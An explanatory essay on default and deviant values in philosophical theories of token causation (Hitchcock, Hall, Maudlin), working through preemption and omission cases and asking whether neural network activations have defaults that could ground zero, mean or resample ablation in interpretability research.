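# Default and deviant values in causal models, and whether neural network activations have a default

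## How can a neural network be described as a causal model?

In the philosophy of causation, a variable's default value is the value it has when nothing acts on it, or the value it normally has. Any other value is deviant. During the 2000s, the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock, Ned Hall and Peter Menzies proposed, each in a different form, that causes are mostly departures from a default such as absence, rest or inaction. For example, poison in a cup of coffee is a departure from the default of ordinary coffee.

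The proposal bears on artificial neural networks because researchers often explain them by switching parts off and watching what changes. If a part has a default value, switching it off means setting it to that value. But the numbers inside a modern network mostly vary over a continuous range, and it is far from obvious that any value in that range counts as a default. Causal models can describe both the poisoned coffee and the network in the same notation.

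### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the method to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, writes a model as a pair ⟨V, E⟩, where V is the set of variables and E is the set of equations. A variable may be binary, with 1 if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't, or it may represent a continuous quantity such as mass. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Hitchcock also assumes that the equations contain no loops, so anyone who knows the exogenous values can calculate the rest in order.

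In these equations, the right side sets the value of the left side, and not the reverse. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the equals sign to an assignment statement in a programming language. They model a forest fire as F = max(L, ML), where L is 1 if lightning strikes and ML is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match. Either is enough to start the fire (F = 1). If the fire starts some other way, we can't infer anything about the lightning or the match.

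An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations alone. To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace the equation for ML with ML = 0 and recompute the other variables. The forest still burns if lightning struck. Because the other equations stay the same, intervening on an effect does not change its causes, so setting F = 0 removes the fire but does not change the value of ML.

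Hitchcock uses interventions to define counterfactual dependence. Y depends on X if setting X to some other value would have changed the value of Y. The word "some" is unproblematic for binary variables, which have only one other value, but it causes problems for variables with more than two values.

### Early Preemption

Token causation is the relation between one particular event and another that it caused, as in "the poison killed the victim". The simplest theory of it identifies token causation with counterfactual dependence. Hitchcock sets out a standard counterexample under the name *Early Preemption*. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and dies. Had Assassin not done so, Backup would have poisoned the coffee instead. Let A be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if Backup does, and D be 1 if Victim dies. The model is:

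- A = 1
- B = not A
- D = A or B

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A = 0 and B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, Assassin does nothing, but Backup steps in and Victim still dies, so the death does not depend on Assassin's act. Assassin's act nevertheless caused the death, so token causation is not the same as dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes such verdicts as almost universally shared, though it names a few dissenters.

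The last row shows that if Backup is held at 0, its actual value, the death does depend on what Assassin does. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl built a definition on this idea, in which a cause is something the effect depends on under a permitted contingency. The definition handles many cases, but Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that there are pairs of stories with equations of exactly the same form where it gives the intuitive answer for one and the wrong answer for the other. Any definition that uses only the equations will have this problem, because it must treat both stories the same way. The model therefore needs more information, and default values are one candidate.

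### Neuron diagrams

Philosophers often draw such cases as "neuron diagrams", which David Lewis introduced in 1986. According to Hitchcock's *What's Wrong with Neuron Diagrams?*, they became a common language for the subject. Circles stand for neurons, arrows for stimulating connections, and lines ending in a dot for inhibiting ones. A shaded circle marks a neuron that fires.

Hall and Paul (2013), in *Metaphysically Reductive Causation*, give an example with five neurons. A and C fire together. C stimulates D, which stimulates E, so E fires. A stimulates B, but C inhibits B, so B doesn't fire. If C had not fired, B would have, and E would have fired anyway. The equations are D = C; B = A and not C; and E = B or D. This example has the same structure as the poisoning story, with C as Assassin, B as Backup, and E as the death.

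A neuron in a neuron diagram has two states by stipulation, firing and dormant, and it stays dormant unless something stimulates it. A brain cell, by contrast, fires repeatedly at a varying rate, often without any obvious prompting, and an artificial neuron outputs a number. The resting state is part of the drawing convention, so anyone who tests a theory of defaults on neuron diagrams starts with the defaults already specified.

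Hall and Paul use neuron diagrams throughout their essay but warn that the diagrams can "outright misrepresent the causal structure of the case". Hitchcock objects to using them to represent everyday cases, such as a rock breaking a window, but not to using them to describe the imaginary neurons themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts its own use of them for this reason.

### From a small network to a transformer

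An artificial neural network is already a set of equations, so it is easy to translate into a causal model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). The input X is exogenous, and the hidden activations H₁ and H₂ and the output Y are endogenous. Once the input and any intervention are fixed, no randomness remains.

For a case with actual numbers, take a network that computes the larger of two numbers, adapted from an example by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*. It has two hidden neurons:

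- Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Z = ½(x₁ + x₂ + Y₁ + Y₂)

ReLU returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. On the input (5, 3), Y₁ is 2, Y₂ is 0, and Z is ½(5 + 3 + 2 + 0) = 5. To intervene on Y₁, we delete its equation and set Y₁ to another number.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has more parts but the same form. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of several hundred to many thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which the transformer carries from layer to layer. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds a vector, called its write, back in.

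Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from their streams, and writes the result. The weights are positive and sum to one. After the heads comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of neurons that works on each token separately. In the simplest design, neuron *i* computes

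$$n_i = \phi(w_i \cdot \mathrm{norm}(r) + b_i)$$

where *r* is the residual stream at that token, *w* and *b* are learned weights and a learned bias, and φ is the activation function: ReLU in older models, usually a smooth curve of similar shape in newer ones. The neuron then writes *n* times a fixed vector of its own. Some models replace the single MLP with several, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

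The "norm" in the formula is a normalisation layer. In the common version, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales the result with learned weights. Replacing one head's write therefore also changes the divisor, so later components receive every other write at a slightly different scale. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

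Each of these activations is a variable, with a separate one for every token position, and each layer's computation supplies the equations. When the network generates text, each new token becomes an input to the next pass, but the causal model still has no loops because each pass has its own variables. Researchers can choose how detailed to make the causal model, for example by using one variable for each neuron or one for a whole layer. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that, for causal models generally, the world determines the equations once someone has chosen the variables, but there need be no objectively right choice of variables.

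A researcher can read any activation in a neural network, replace it, and rerun everything downstream exactly, which is not possible with a poisoning. Geiger and colleagues draw the same contrast with weather, brains and economies. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) similarly calls networks complete causal graphs because they fully account for how an input becomes an output.

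However, complete access does not yield token causes. On the input (5, 3) in the small network above, the output depends on Y₁, since other values of Y₁ give other outputs. It also depends on Y₂, which is 0, since setting Y₂ to 4 changes Z to 7. But no input makes Y₁ and Y₂ positive together, so the dependence on Y₂ here rests on a state that the network never reaches by itself. Because a variable can be set to any number, some value will nearly always make a difference, so nearly everything upstream of the output passes Hitchcock's test for dependence. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) makes the same point about experiments. Interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to all the neurons downstream, and so merely reproduce the network's architecture.

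### Ablation and patching

In practice, researchers pick a particular replacement value rather than asking whether some value would make a difference. An ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that does not carry its information about the current input. Researchers call this replacement value the baseline.

Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of inputs; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes that average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation replaces it with the same component's activation on another input, chosen at random. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resample ablation inserts many different activations and averages their effects. The results can differ when a later layer is nonlinear.

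Activation patching also borrows an activation from another run, but the researcher chooses the second input to differ from the first in one respect. In Mueller's grammatical example, the researcher runs the model on "The managers" and stores one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The manager" twice, first normally and then with the stored activation in place of the component's own, and measures how much the difference between the model's scores for "is" and "are" changes. The term "patching" is used loosely, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists resample ablation as a form of it.

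For any single run, all of these are interventions in the strict sense, but the small network shows how much the choice among them can matter. With the input kept at (5, 3), Y₁ is 2 and the output is 5. If the reference set is (5, 3), (10, 3) and (2, 6), the values of Y₁ are 2, 7 and 0, with a mean of 3.

| Ablation of Y₁ | Value inserted | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | −1 |
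| Mean | 3 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Resample, from (10, 3) | 7 | 7.5 | +2.5 |

Y₁ raised the output according to the first row but lowered it according to the other two, even though all three rows are correct calculations from the same equations. Results for real language models could mathematically be just as unstable, but experiments are needed to find out whether they are.

Many researchers distrust the use of zero, in the first row. Heimersheim and Nanda write that zero has no special meaning as an activation, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats an earlier complaint that the zero point is arbitrary. Zeroing can also cause a practical problem. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later ones into states they would not normally enter,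 because all components share one residual stream. Means and resampled values usually stay closer to what the network produces in ordinary use. However, they remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever is constant. This makes them good tools for isolating a narrow task, but rather odd choices for representing a component's absence.

Mueller allows one exception to the distrust of zero, for units "whose default values are 0". This assumes that someone can tell which units those are. In *Early Preemption*, the meaning of "without Assassin's act" is clear because A has only one other value, which stands for doing nothing. The equations determine what follows if Y₁ is 0, 3 or 7, but they do not determine which of these values, if any, amounts to running the network without Y₁.

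## How does Hitchcock separate default values from deviant ones?

In addition to the variables and equations of a causal model, Hitchcock has the modeller list which values of each variable are defaults. All other values are deviant. The default is the value we would expect if we had no information about intervening causes. In the poisoning stories, putting poison in the coffee, giving an antidote and dying are deviant, and their absences are defaults. Hitchcock usually writes 0 for the default and 1 for the deviant value.

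### Self-sustaining states

The definition rests on the claim that some states sustain themselves, meaning that a system in such a state stays there unless something disturbs it. We identify these states using a scientific or folk theory. In Newtonian physics, for example, an object keeps its velocity when no force acts on it, but not its acceleration.

Which value is the default can depend on the level of analysis. Most people assume that a living person will stay alive unless something kills them, which makes "alive" the default. A physiologist knows that staying alive takes constant work by many delicate systems, and might treat death as the default. Hitchcock considers letting only genuine laws of nature determine the default, but he wants a theory that fits ordinary causal judgments, which people make using folk theories.

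Whether a state is a default also depends on the situation. In an ordinary murder story, the default is that Victim is alive at the end. In the story of Jesus raising Lazarus, the default is that Lazarus is dead at the end, because he was dead at the start and we expect the dead to stay dead.

Hitchcock also offers some rules of thumb:

- Temporary actions and events tend to be deviant.
- For human actions, anything that requires voluntary bodily motion tends to be deviant, and anything compatible with keeping still tends to be a default.
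- Deviant outcomes typically seem to need an explanation, while default outcomes often don't.

Deviant values often correspond to positive events and default values to absences, but a default need not be an "off" state. Suppose poison kills Victim only because normal digestion carries it into the bloodstream. Digestion is an active process, but its normal operation is the default because it continues unless something interferes.

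A variable with more than two values can have several defaults or several deviant values. For instance, a variable for Victim's fate might be 0 for survival, 1 for a painful death and 2 for a painless one. Hitchcock treats survival as the default and both kinds of death as deviant.

### The Principle of Sufficient Reason

Hitchcock's rule for using defaults is a restricted version of Leibniz's principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. He applies it only to deviant values. The variables on the right side of X's equation are X's parents. Under Hitchcock's Principle of Sufficient Reason, if X has parents and they all take default values, X takes a default value too. Equivalently, a variable with parents can take a deviant value only if at least one parent does. Exogenous variables satisfy the principle trivially because they have no parents in the model, and neuron diagrams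 have it built in.

Models can violate the principle. When one does, we understand that it has left out a variable whose deviant value would account for the unexplained deviation. Hitchcock uses this idea of an incomplete story to distinguish two kinds of dependence in a case called *Omission*.

Assassin poisons Victim's coffee. Bodyguard has an antidote but doesn't administer it, and Victim dies. Let A be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if Bodyguard gives the antidote, and D be 1 if Victim dies. The equations are:

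- A = 1
- B = 0
- D = A and not B

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Victim's death depends counterfactually on Assassin poisoning the coffee and, in the same way, on Bodyguard withholding an antidote, but the two don't feel alike. "Assassin poisoned the coffee and Victim died" is a satisfactory story by itself, while "Bodyguard withheld an antidote and Victim died" leaves out the poison that made an antidote necessary.

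Hitchcock defines the causal network connecting X to Y as the set containing X, Y and every variable on a path of arrows from X to Y. The network is self-contained if each variable with parents inside it takes a default value whenever all of those parents do. For this test, parents outside the network keep their actual values.

The network connecting A to D is {A, D}. If A is set to its default, 0, and B stays at its actual value, 0, then D takes its default value, 0, so the network is self-contained. The network connecting B to D is {B, D}. B is already at its default, and A, which is outside this network, stays at its actual value, 1. D then takes the deviant value 1 even though its only parent in the network is at its default, so this network is not self-contained.

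Hitchcock's main thesis is that in a self-contained network, X = x is a token cause of Y = y if and only if Y counterfactually depends on X. So Assassin's act is a token cause of the death. The thesis doesn't apply to Bodyguard's inaction. Hitchcock calls the death's dependence on that inaction "parasitic", because the dependence exists only because of the process that Assassin started.

### Two stories with the same equations

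*Early Preemption*, the story of Assassin and the standby poisoner Backup, fails the test in a different way. The network connecting A to D is {A, B, D}, and B = not A. When Assassin does nothing, Backup acts, so B takes a deviant value although its only parent is at its default, and the network is therefore not self-contained. The death doesn't depend on Assassin's act, but since the thesis doesn't apply, this lack of dependence is no evidence against Assassin being a cause.

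Compare a staged rescue. A bodyguard who wants a promotion puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. A friend then adds poison, which the friend would not have done without the antidote in place. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Let A be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and B be 1 if the friend adds the poison:

- A = 1
- B = A
- D = B and not A

If we replace "poison" with "no poison" and "dies" with "survives", the equations become those of *Early Preemption*, so the equations alone don't distinguish the two stories. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both the antidote and Assassin's poison as causes. But many people, though not all, deny that the antidote caused Victim to survive, since it countered a threat that would not have existed without it.

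The default values distinguish the stories. In the staged rescue, setting A to 0 makes B equal 0, and when both are 0, D is 0. Every variable then takes its default value, so the network is self-contained. Because the network is self-contained and survival doesn't depend on the antidote, the antidote is not a cause.

There are four possible results in all:

| | Self-contained network | Network not self-contained |
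|---|---|---|
| Y depends on X | X is a cause (Assassin in *Omission*) | Parasitic dependence (Bodyguard in *Omission*) |
| Y does not depend on X | X is not a cause (the staged rescue) | Another theory must decide (*Early Preemption*) |

Hitchcock's account has a significant gap in the bottom right cell. Defaults explain why we don't feel compelled to acquit Assassin in *Early Preemption*, but they give no grounds for convicting Assassin. For that, Hitchcock suggests using something like Halpern and Pearl's definition, restricted to cases in this cell. He is confident only that people are strongly inclined to judge in line with his thesis, and he suspects that no single coherent concept lies behind judgments of token causation.

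### Do only deviations cause?

It is tempting to summarise all this as "only deviations from a default are causes". That is not quite Hitchcock's view.

First, he stays agnostic on whether parasitic dependence is causation, so he doesn't deny that Bodyguard's inaction is a cause. He claims only that parasitic dependence differs from the standard cases in a way we can describe. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count omissions as genuine causes, Helen Beebee does not, and Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status.

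Outcomes can also depend parasitically on deviant values. In a version of *Omission* where Bodyguard gives the antidote and Victim survives, Bodyguard's act is deviant. But if we set B back to 0, Victim dies, because the poison is still there. The network from B to D is not self-contained, and survival depends on the antidote only parasitically. The same holds for an antidote too weak to save Victim but strong enough to make the death painless. Giving it is a deviant act that changes the outcome, but only by affecting a death that the poison causes.

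A default value can be a full token cause under the thesis. Suppose a model contains only A and D, where D = A, and Assassin refrains. The network is self-contained, and Victim would have died if Assassin had acted, so Assassin's restraint counts as a cause of Victim's survival.

The thesis does rule out a default value causing a deviant one in a self-contained network. If X is at its default, then every later variable up to and including Y must be at its default too. A more accurate summary would be that defaults alone never produce deviations, and even this holds only if the model omits nothing relevant.

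### Inertial variables

Some variables have no fixed default. Consider an object's velocity at a particular moment. In Aristotelian physics, objects come to rest unless something moves them, so the default velocity is zero. In Newtonian physics, no particular velocity is the default. An object keeps whatever velocity it had before, unless a net force acts on it. Hitchcock calls such a variable inertial. If V<sub>t</sub> is the velocity at one time and V<sub>t′</sub> the velocity at a later time, then Def(V<sub>t′</sub>) = V<sub>t</sub>. (The residual stream of a transformer, which keeps its value between layers except for what components add, invites the same treatment.)

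The idea does real work in a puzzle called *Late Preemption*. Assassin and Badgirl both poison Victim's coffee, which Victim drinks at noon. Assassin's poison kills within an hour, while Badgirl's takes between one and two hours. Victim is dead by 1:00, and would have been dead by 2:00 with Badgirl's poison alone. Let D₁ be 1 if Victim is dead at 1:00, and D₂ be 1 if Victim is dead at 2:00:

- A = 1
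- B = 1
- D₁ = A
- D₂ = B or D₁

D₂ is inertial, with Def(D₂) = D₁. By default, someone alive at 1:00 will still be alive at 2:00, and someone dead at 1:00 will still be dead.

Badgirl's network is {B, D₂}. D₁ is outside it and stays at 1. Setting B to 0 leaves D₂ at 1, which is D₂'s default because Victim was already dead at 1:00. The network is therefore self-contained, and since D₂ doesn't depend on B, Badgirl is not a cause of Victim's being dead at 2:00. If D₂'s default had been "alive", the network would not have been self-contained, and the thesis couldn't have excluded Badgirl as a cause.

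Assassin's network, {A, D₁, D₂}, by contrast, is not self-contained. If D₁ were 0, Badgirl's poison would still make D₂ equal 1, which would be a deviation from being alive at 1:00. Assassin can therefore still count as a cause under a further theory. The difference reflects the informal idea that nobody can kill a person who is already dead.

### Who decides what the defaults are?

All of these verdicts depend on the assignment of defaults, and the rules of thumb leave room for argument. As Livengood, Sytsma and Rose, in *Following the FAD*, point out, a modeller who can choose defaults freely can use the same thesis to reach opposite conclusions. ("FAD" stands for the demand that theories of causation match the judgments of ordinary people.)

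They tested the theory on a story in which a computer system crashes if two people log in at once. Company policy allows Lauren to log in but not Jane. Both log in, and the system crashes. By the rules of thumb, not logging in is the default for both, since logging in is a temporary action that requires bodily motion. Both networks are then self-contained and the crash depends on each woman's login, so according to the theory both should count as causes. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), 72 participants gave an average of 5.21 to the statement that Jane caused the crash, but only 2.42 to the same statement about Lauren.

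One could rescue the theory by making "logs in" the default for Lauren, on the grounds that permitted behaviour needs no explanation. The crash would then depend on Lauren only parasitically. But this default depends on the policy, so without a policy both women should count as causes again. When Livengood and colleagues removed the policy from the story, a new group of 71 participants gave both women an average rating of 2.70. People seem to have been blaming Jane for breaking the rule rather than excusing Lauren for following it.

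This is a bigger problem for a theory meant to capture ordinary judgments than for the narrower idea that some states persist when nothing disturbs them, because that idea doesn't depend on the participants' views about company policy.

Hitchcock later moved away from that narrower idea. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) replace the list of default values with a ranking of whole situations by how normal they are, though some pairs may be incomparable. The ranking can depend on frequency, moral rules, laws, standards of proper functioning, the state of a system at some starting time, or the way it would develop undisturbed. A counterfactual situation can then help to establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what really happened.

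Suppose a neighbour doesn't water some flowers, and they die in the heat. If the neighbour had promised to water them, a situation in which they get water is at least as normal as the actual one, so the neighbour's inaction can be a cause. The inaction can't be a cause if watering them would have been strange. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that this makes token causation partly subjective, but they hold that the equations remain objective and that people can still criticise a choice of defaults on rational grounds, as lawyers do when they argue over who caused a harm.

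Other philosophers doubt that defaults are needed. According to Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue that key pairs of stories with matching equations stop matching once we improve one of the models. Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, replies that one can imagine simple systems of neurons with the same structures. The equations describe these systems correctly without simplification, so there is nothing obvious to improve.

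### Variables with more than two values

Hitchcock raises a doubt about his own thesis that is important for continuous quantities. If X and Y have many possible values, some changes to X may alter Y while others don't, or every change to X may alter Y only slightly. It is then unclear how much dependence, and what kind, makes X = x a cause. Hitchcock offers no comprehensive answer, but he suggests that causal claims often involve a contrast. For example, poison might cause someone to die painlessly rather than survive, but not to die painlessly rather than painfully.

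Gallow notes that almost all of the 2007 examples use variables with one default and one deviant value, and restates the thesis for variables with any number of values. The restated thesis applies when the network is self-contained, every variable in it has exactly one default, and one of the two values of X being compared is its default. In that case, X's being x rather than x* causes Y = y if and only if Y = y depends on X's being x rather than x*. When X's actual value is deviant, the alternative to try is therefore the default, but the thesis doesn't specify how large a change in Y has to be.

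The condition that a variable have exactly one default is hard to meet. Gallow describes a switch that sends current down either a left or a right wire. It stays in whichever position it is in, and neither position seems more of a default. In other cases, defaults come in degrees. For a chef, doing nothing is more of a default than cooking an ordinary meal, which is more of a default than cooking a poisoned one. For such rankings, Gallow gives a second version of the principle, which requires that moving a variable's parents towards their defaults never moves the variable further from its own.

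The thesis also requires defaults for variables other than the supposed cause. In the small neural network that computes the larger of two numbers, zeroing Y₁ on the input (5, 3) lowers the output Z from 5 to 4. If 0 is the default for both Y₁ and Z, then 4 is a deviant output, the causal network from Y₁ to Z is not self-contained, and Z depends on Y₁ only parasitically. But the default for Z could instead be the average of the two inputs, which the neural network outputs whenever both hidden neurons are at 0. In that case 4 is the default output, the causal network is self-contained, and Y₁ is a full token cause of Z.

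If we assign no default values, then no variable's parents ever all take default values, so every causal network automatically passes the test for self-containment. Every network also passes if we treat every value as a default. In both cases the thesis reduces to the simple theory that causation is counterfactual dependence, and has the same problems.

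## How does Hall use default states to say what causes what?

Hitchcock's defaults explain why Assassin might still be a cause in *Early Preemption*, but they can't establish that it is one. Ned Hall's *Structural Equations and Causation*, also from 2007, uses default states to reach that conclusion directly. Hall removes some events from a situation without letting new ones occur, then checks whether the effect depends on the supposed cause.

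### Two diagrams with the same equations

Hall argues for defaults using pairs of neuron diagrams. One is the preemption diagram described earlier, in which C makes E fire through D and stops the backup, A, from making E fire through B.

The other is a "short circuit". C fires and stimulates both B and D. B would make E fire, but D inhibits E, so E stays dormant. Another neuron, A, could also have stimulated B, but it doesn't fire. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow (2018) compares this to a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since it created the only threat that the hiker escaped. Likewise, C's firing didn't cause E to stay dormant.

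If 1 means "fires" for every neuron, the two diagrams have different equations. But the rules for causal models don't require that labelling. In the last column below, 1 means "dormant" for A, B and E in the short circuit, and still means "fires" for C and D.

| Preemption | Short circuit | Short circuit, relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| D = C | D = C | D = C |
| B = A and not C | B = A or C | B = A and not C |
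| E = B or D | E = B and not D | E = B or D |

The last column now matches the first, and so do the actual values: A, C, D and E are 1, and B is 0. A theory that uses only equations and values must therefore give C the same causal status in both diagrams. Yet C caused E to fire in the first diagram but did not cause E to stay dormant in the second. Halpern and Hitchcock also class the staged rescue as a short circuit, since the antidote leads the friend to add the poison and then neutralises it.

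Hall argues that dormancy and firing are different kinds of state. A dormant neuron is doing what neurons do when left alone, while a firing neuron has departed from that. The relabelling is mathematically harmless, but it hides this difference. We could insist that 1 always means "fires", but then the labels would encode the defaults, and we would still need to know which label to give each state.

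### What a system would do if nothing acted on it

Gallow writes that a theory using defaults is incomplete without an independent account of which values are defaults. Hall identifies a system's default by asking what it would do if nothing acted on it. An idealised neuron would stay dormant, so dormancy is its default.

Hall also borrows an example about a Newtonian particle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin's *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*. In Maudlin's imagined world, forces act only between particles less than an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre) apart. Particle P is at rest and later starts to move. In the meantime, only particle Q has come that close to P, so we can conclude that the collision with Q caused P to move.

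We can draw this conclusion without knowing what would have happened if Q had missed. The area might be full of devices that track Q and would launch an identical particle if Q strayed from its path. P might then have moved the same way without Q. As long as none of the devices fires, they are irrelevant to what caused the motion.

The reasoning depends on Newton's first law, by which P would have stayed at rest if no force had acted on it. Maudlin calls a set of laws quasi-Newtonian if some of them describe how things behave when nothing acts on them and others describe when and how they deviate from that behaviour. In such cases, an effect is primarily a deviation, and a cause is whatever appears in the laws of deviation. If anything causes a resting body to stay at rest, it is at most a "second-class cause". Maudlin says people understand computers this way too. A running program follows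 a certain course until someone presses a key, so a system's inertial behaviour can involve a lot of activity.

Maudlin concludes that we should stop analysing causation in terms of counterfactual dependence. Hall still treats dependence as the sign of causation, but he uses defaults to choose which situations to check for dependence.

Hall admits that his test is itself causal, because "acting on" something is a way of causing things to happen to it. The test therefore can't be part of a definition of causation in wholly non-causal terms. The causal wording is also hard to replace, as Hall shows with the example of a living person. We ordinarily treat staying alive as a person's default, so we can't define the default as what a person would do with nothing else around, because a person in empty space would soon die. We also can't define it as a state in which nothing changes, because a living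 body is always changing.

The test is still useful where people agree on what counts as interference, as they do for the particle and the idealised neuron. It gives the expected answer for the living person only if we first decide that air and food are part of the normal background.

### Reductions

A reduction is a variant of the actual situation in which every variable has either its actual value or its default value. We look for one by changing one or more exogenous variables and recomputing the rest from the equations. Some events may disappear as a result, but if any variable takes a new deviant value, the variant is not a reduction.

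Suppose that C and E both occur. On Hall's account, C is a cause of E if and only if E depends on C, either in the actual situation or in a reduction in which C and E still occur.

In the preemption diagram, A and C are the exogenous variables, and dormancy, 0, is the default for every neuron.

| | A | C | B | D | E | Reduction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
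| Set A = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Set C = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No, because B fires |
| Set A = 0 and C = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but E is dormant |

In the actual situation, E does not depend on C, because if C had not fired, B would have fired and made E fire anyway. The situation in which A is dormant is a reduction, because A is at its default and every other neuron does what it actually did. C and E still fire in this reduction, but E now depends on C, because E would be dormant if C were dormant too. C is therefore a cause of E's firing.

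A is a cause of E only if E depends on A in some situation of the permitted kind. E doesn't depend on A in the actual situation, because E fires with or without A. If we remove C, E does depend on A, but B then fires. B was actually dormant, and dormancy is also its default, so this variant contains an event that never happened and isn't a reduction. The backup A is therefore not a cause.

In the short circuit, we cannot make the change to A that made C count as a cause earlier, because A is already dormant and its only other value, firing, would be a new event. Setting C to 0 leaves E dormant, so E's dormancy does not depend on C in any reduction. Hall's account also does not count E's dormancy as an effect, because it requires E to occur. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (2014) describes Hall as rejecting causation by omission altogether, and develops a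 revised version of his account that allows omissions and probabilities.

Halpern and Pearl's definition would also count C as a cause in the preemption diagram, because it allows B to be held at 0 while C is changed, even though B's own equation would make it fire. Hall instead removes the neuron that would have made B fire. Each of Hall's reductions is therefore something the system could do from a different starting point, with all its equations intact.

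### Why the choice of variables matters

The account can give the wrong answer if the model leaves something out. Suppose we draw the preemption diagram without B and D. The remaining equation is E = A or C, which correctly describes when E fires. If we set C to 0, A and E keep their actual value of 1, so the result looks like a reduction. E depends on A in it, so the account counts A, the backup, as a cause. The mistake arises because B would have fired with C set to 0, but the model has no variable for B. Hall allows for this when he writes that some variants "will be modeled as" reductions.

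Leaving variables out of a model can also make Hall's account miss a genuine cause. In Hitchcock's model of *Early Preemption*, Assassin's act is the only exogenous variable. If Assassin does nothing, Backup poisons the coffee, which is a new deviant event. There is therefore no reduction in which the death depends on Assassin's act, so the act doesn't count as a cause in this model.

The remedy is to add a variable, R, for whether Backup is ready to act, and change Backup's equation from B = not A to B = R and not A. If we set R to 0, Backup still does nothing, Assassin still poisons the coffee, and Victim still dies. This is a reduction as long as being unready is the default, and Victim's death depends on Assassin in this reduction.

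That condition is plausible for a hired killer, but not for every backup. A hospital generator that has been on standby for years, ready to start if the mains power fails, will remain on standby unless something disturbs it. By Hall's test, standby therefore appears to be its default, so no reduction can remove this backup. Hall's account then implies, absurdly, that the mains power is not a cause of the lights being on, because they would have stayed on without it. Maudlin's devices, which are loaded and waiting, present the same difficulty.

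One could extend the model back to include the generator's installation, which is an event and so can be removed in a reduction. But then whether the mains power counts as keeping the lights on depends on how far back the model goes.

### Variables with more than two values

*Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* points out that Hall describes reductions in two ways. He first calls a reduction a variant in which "strictly fewer" events occur, but then defines it using actual and default values. The difference hardly matters for a neuron that either fires or doesn't, but it does matter for one that can fire at different strengths. If such a neuron fires at half its actual strength, no extra event has occurred, yet its value is neither actual nor default.

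The definition becomes restrictive when we apply it to the small network that outputs the larger of two numbers. Suppose that 0 is the default for every variable, and that the input is (5, 3), so Y₁ is 2 and Y₂ is 0. If we set the first input to 0, Y₂ becomes 3. If we set the second input to 0, Y₁ becomes 5. In both cases, a hidden neuron takes a value that is neither its actual value nor its default, so we don't have a reduction. If we set both inputs to 0, we do have a reduction, but every other variable is then 0 too, including the output we wanted to explain.

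Hall's account can then use only dependence in the actual run, which is ambiguous here. In a neuron diagram, a neuron that depends on another would not have fired if the other had not fired. In the small network, setting Y₁ to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 4, not to its default of 0. Y₁ is therefore a cause of the output if dependence means any change at all, but not if it means a return to the default. On the second reading, neither input is a cause either, since setting just one of them to 0 gives an output of 3 or 5.

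### Hitchcock's counterexamples

In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hitchcock (2009) replied to Hall's critique of structural equations and gave six counterexamples to Hall's own theory. Gallow cites this reply when listing Hall's theory among those that count certain irrelevant events as causes. One of Gallow's examples of such an event is setting a switch that only determines which route a current takes.

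In Gallow's story, a lamp has a left wire and a right wire, and current through either will light it. In the morning, Filipa flips a switch from right to left. In the evening, Phoebe turns on the power, current flows through the left wire, and the lamp lights. Phoebe can take credit for the light, but Filipa can't, because the lamp would also have lit with the switch on the right.

Hall's account handles this version correctly. In the actual situation, the lamp would be lit with or without Filipa's flip. The only other thing we could remove is the power, and without it the lamp doesn't light. There is no suitable reduction, so the flip is not a cause.

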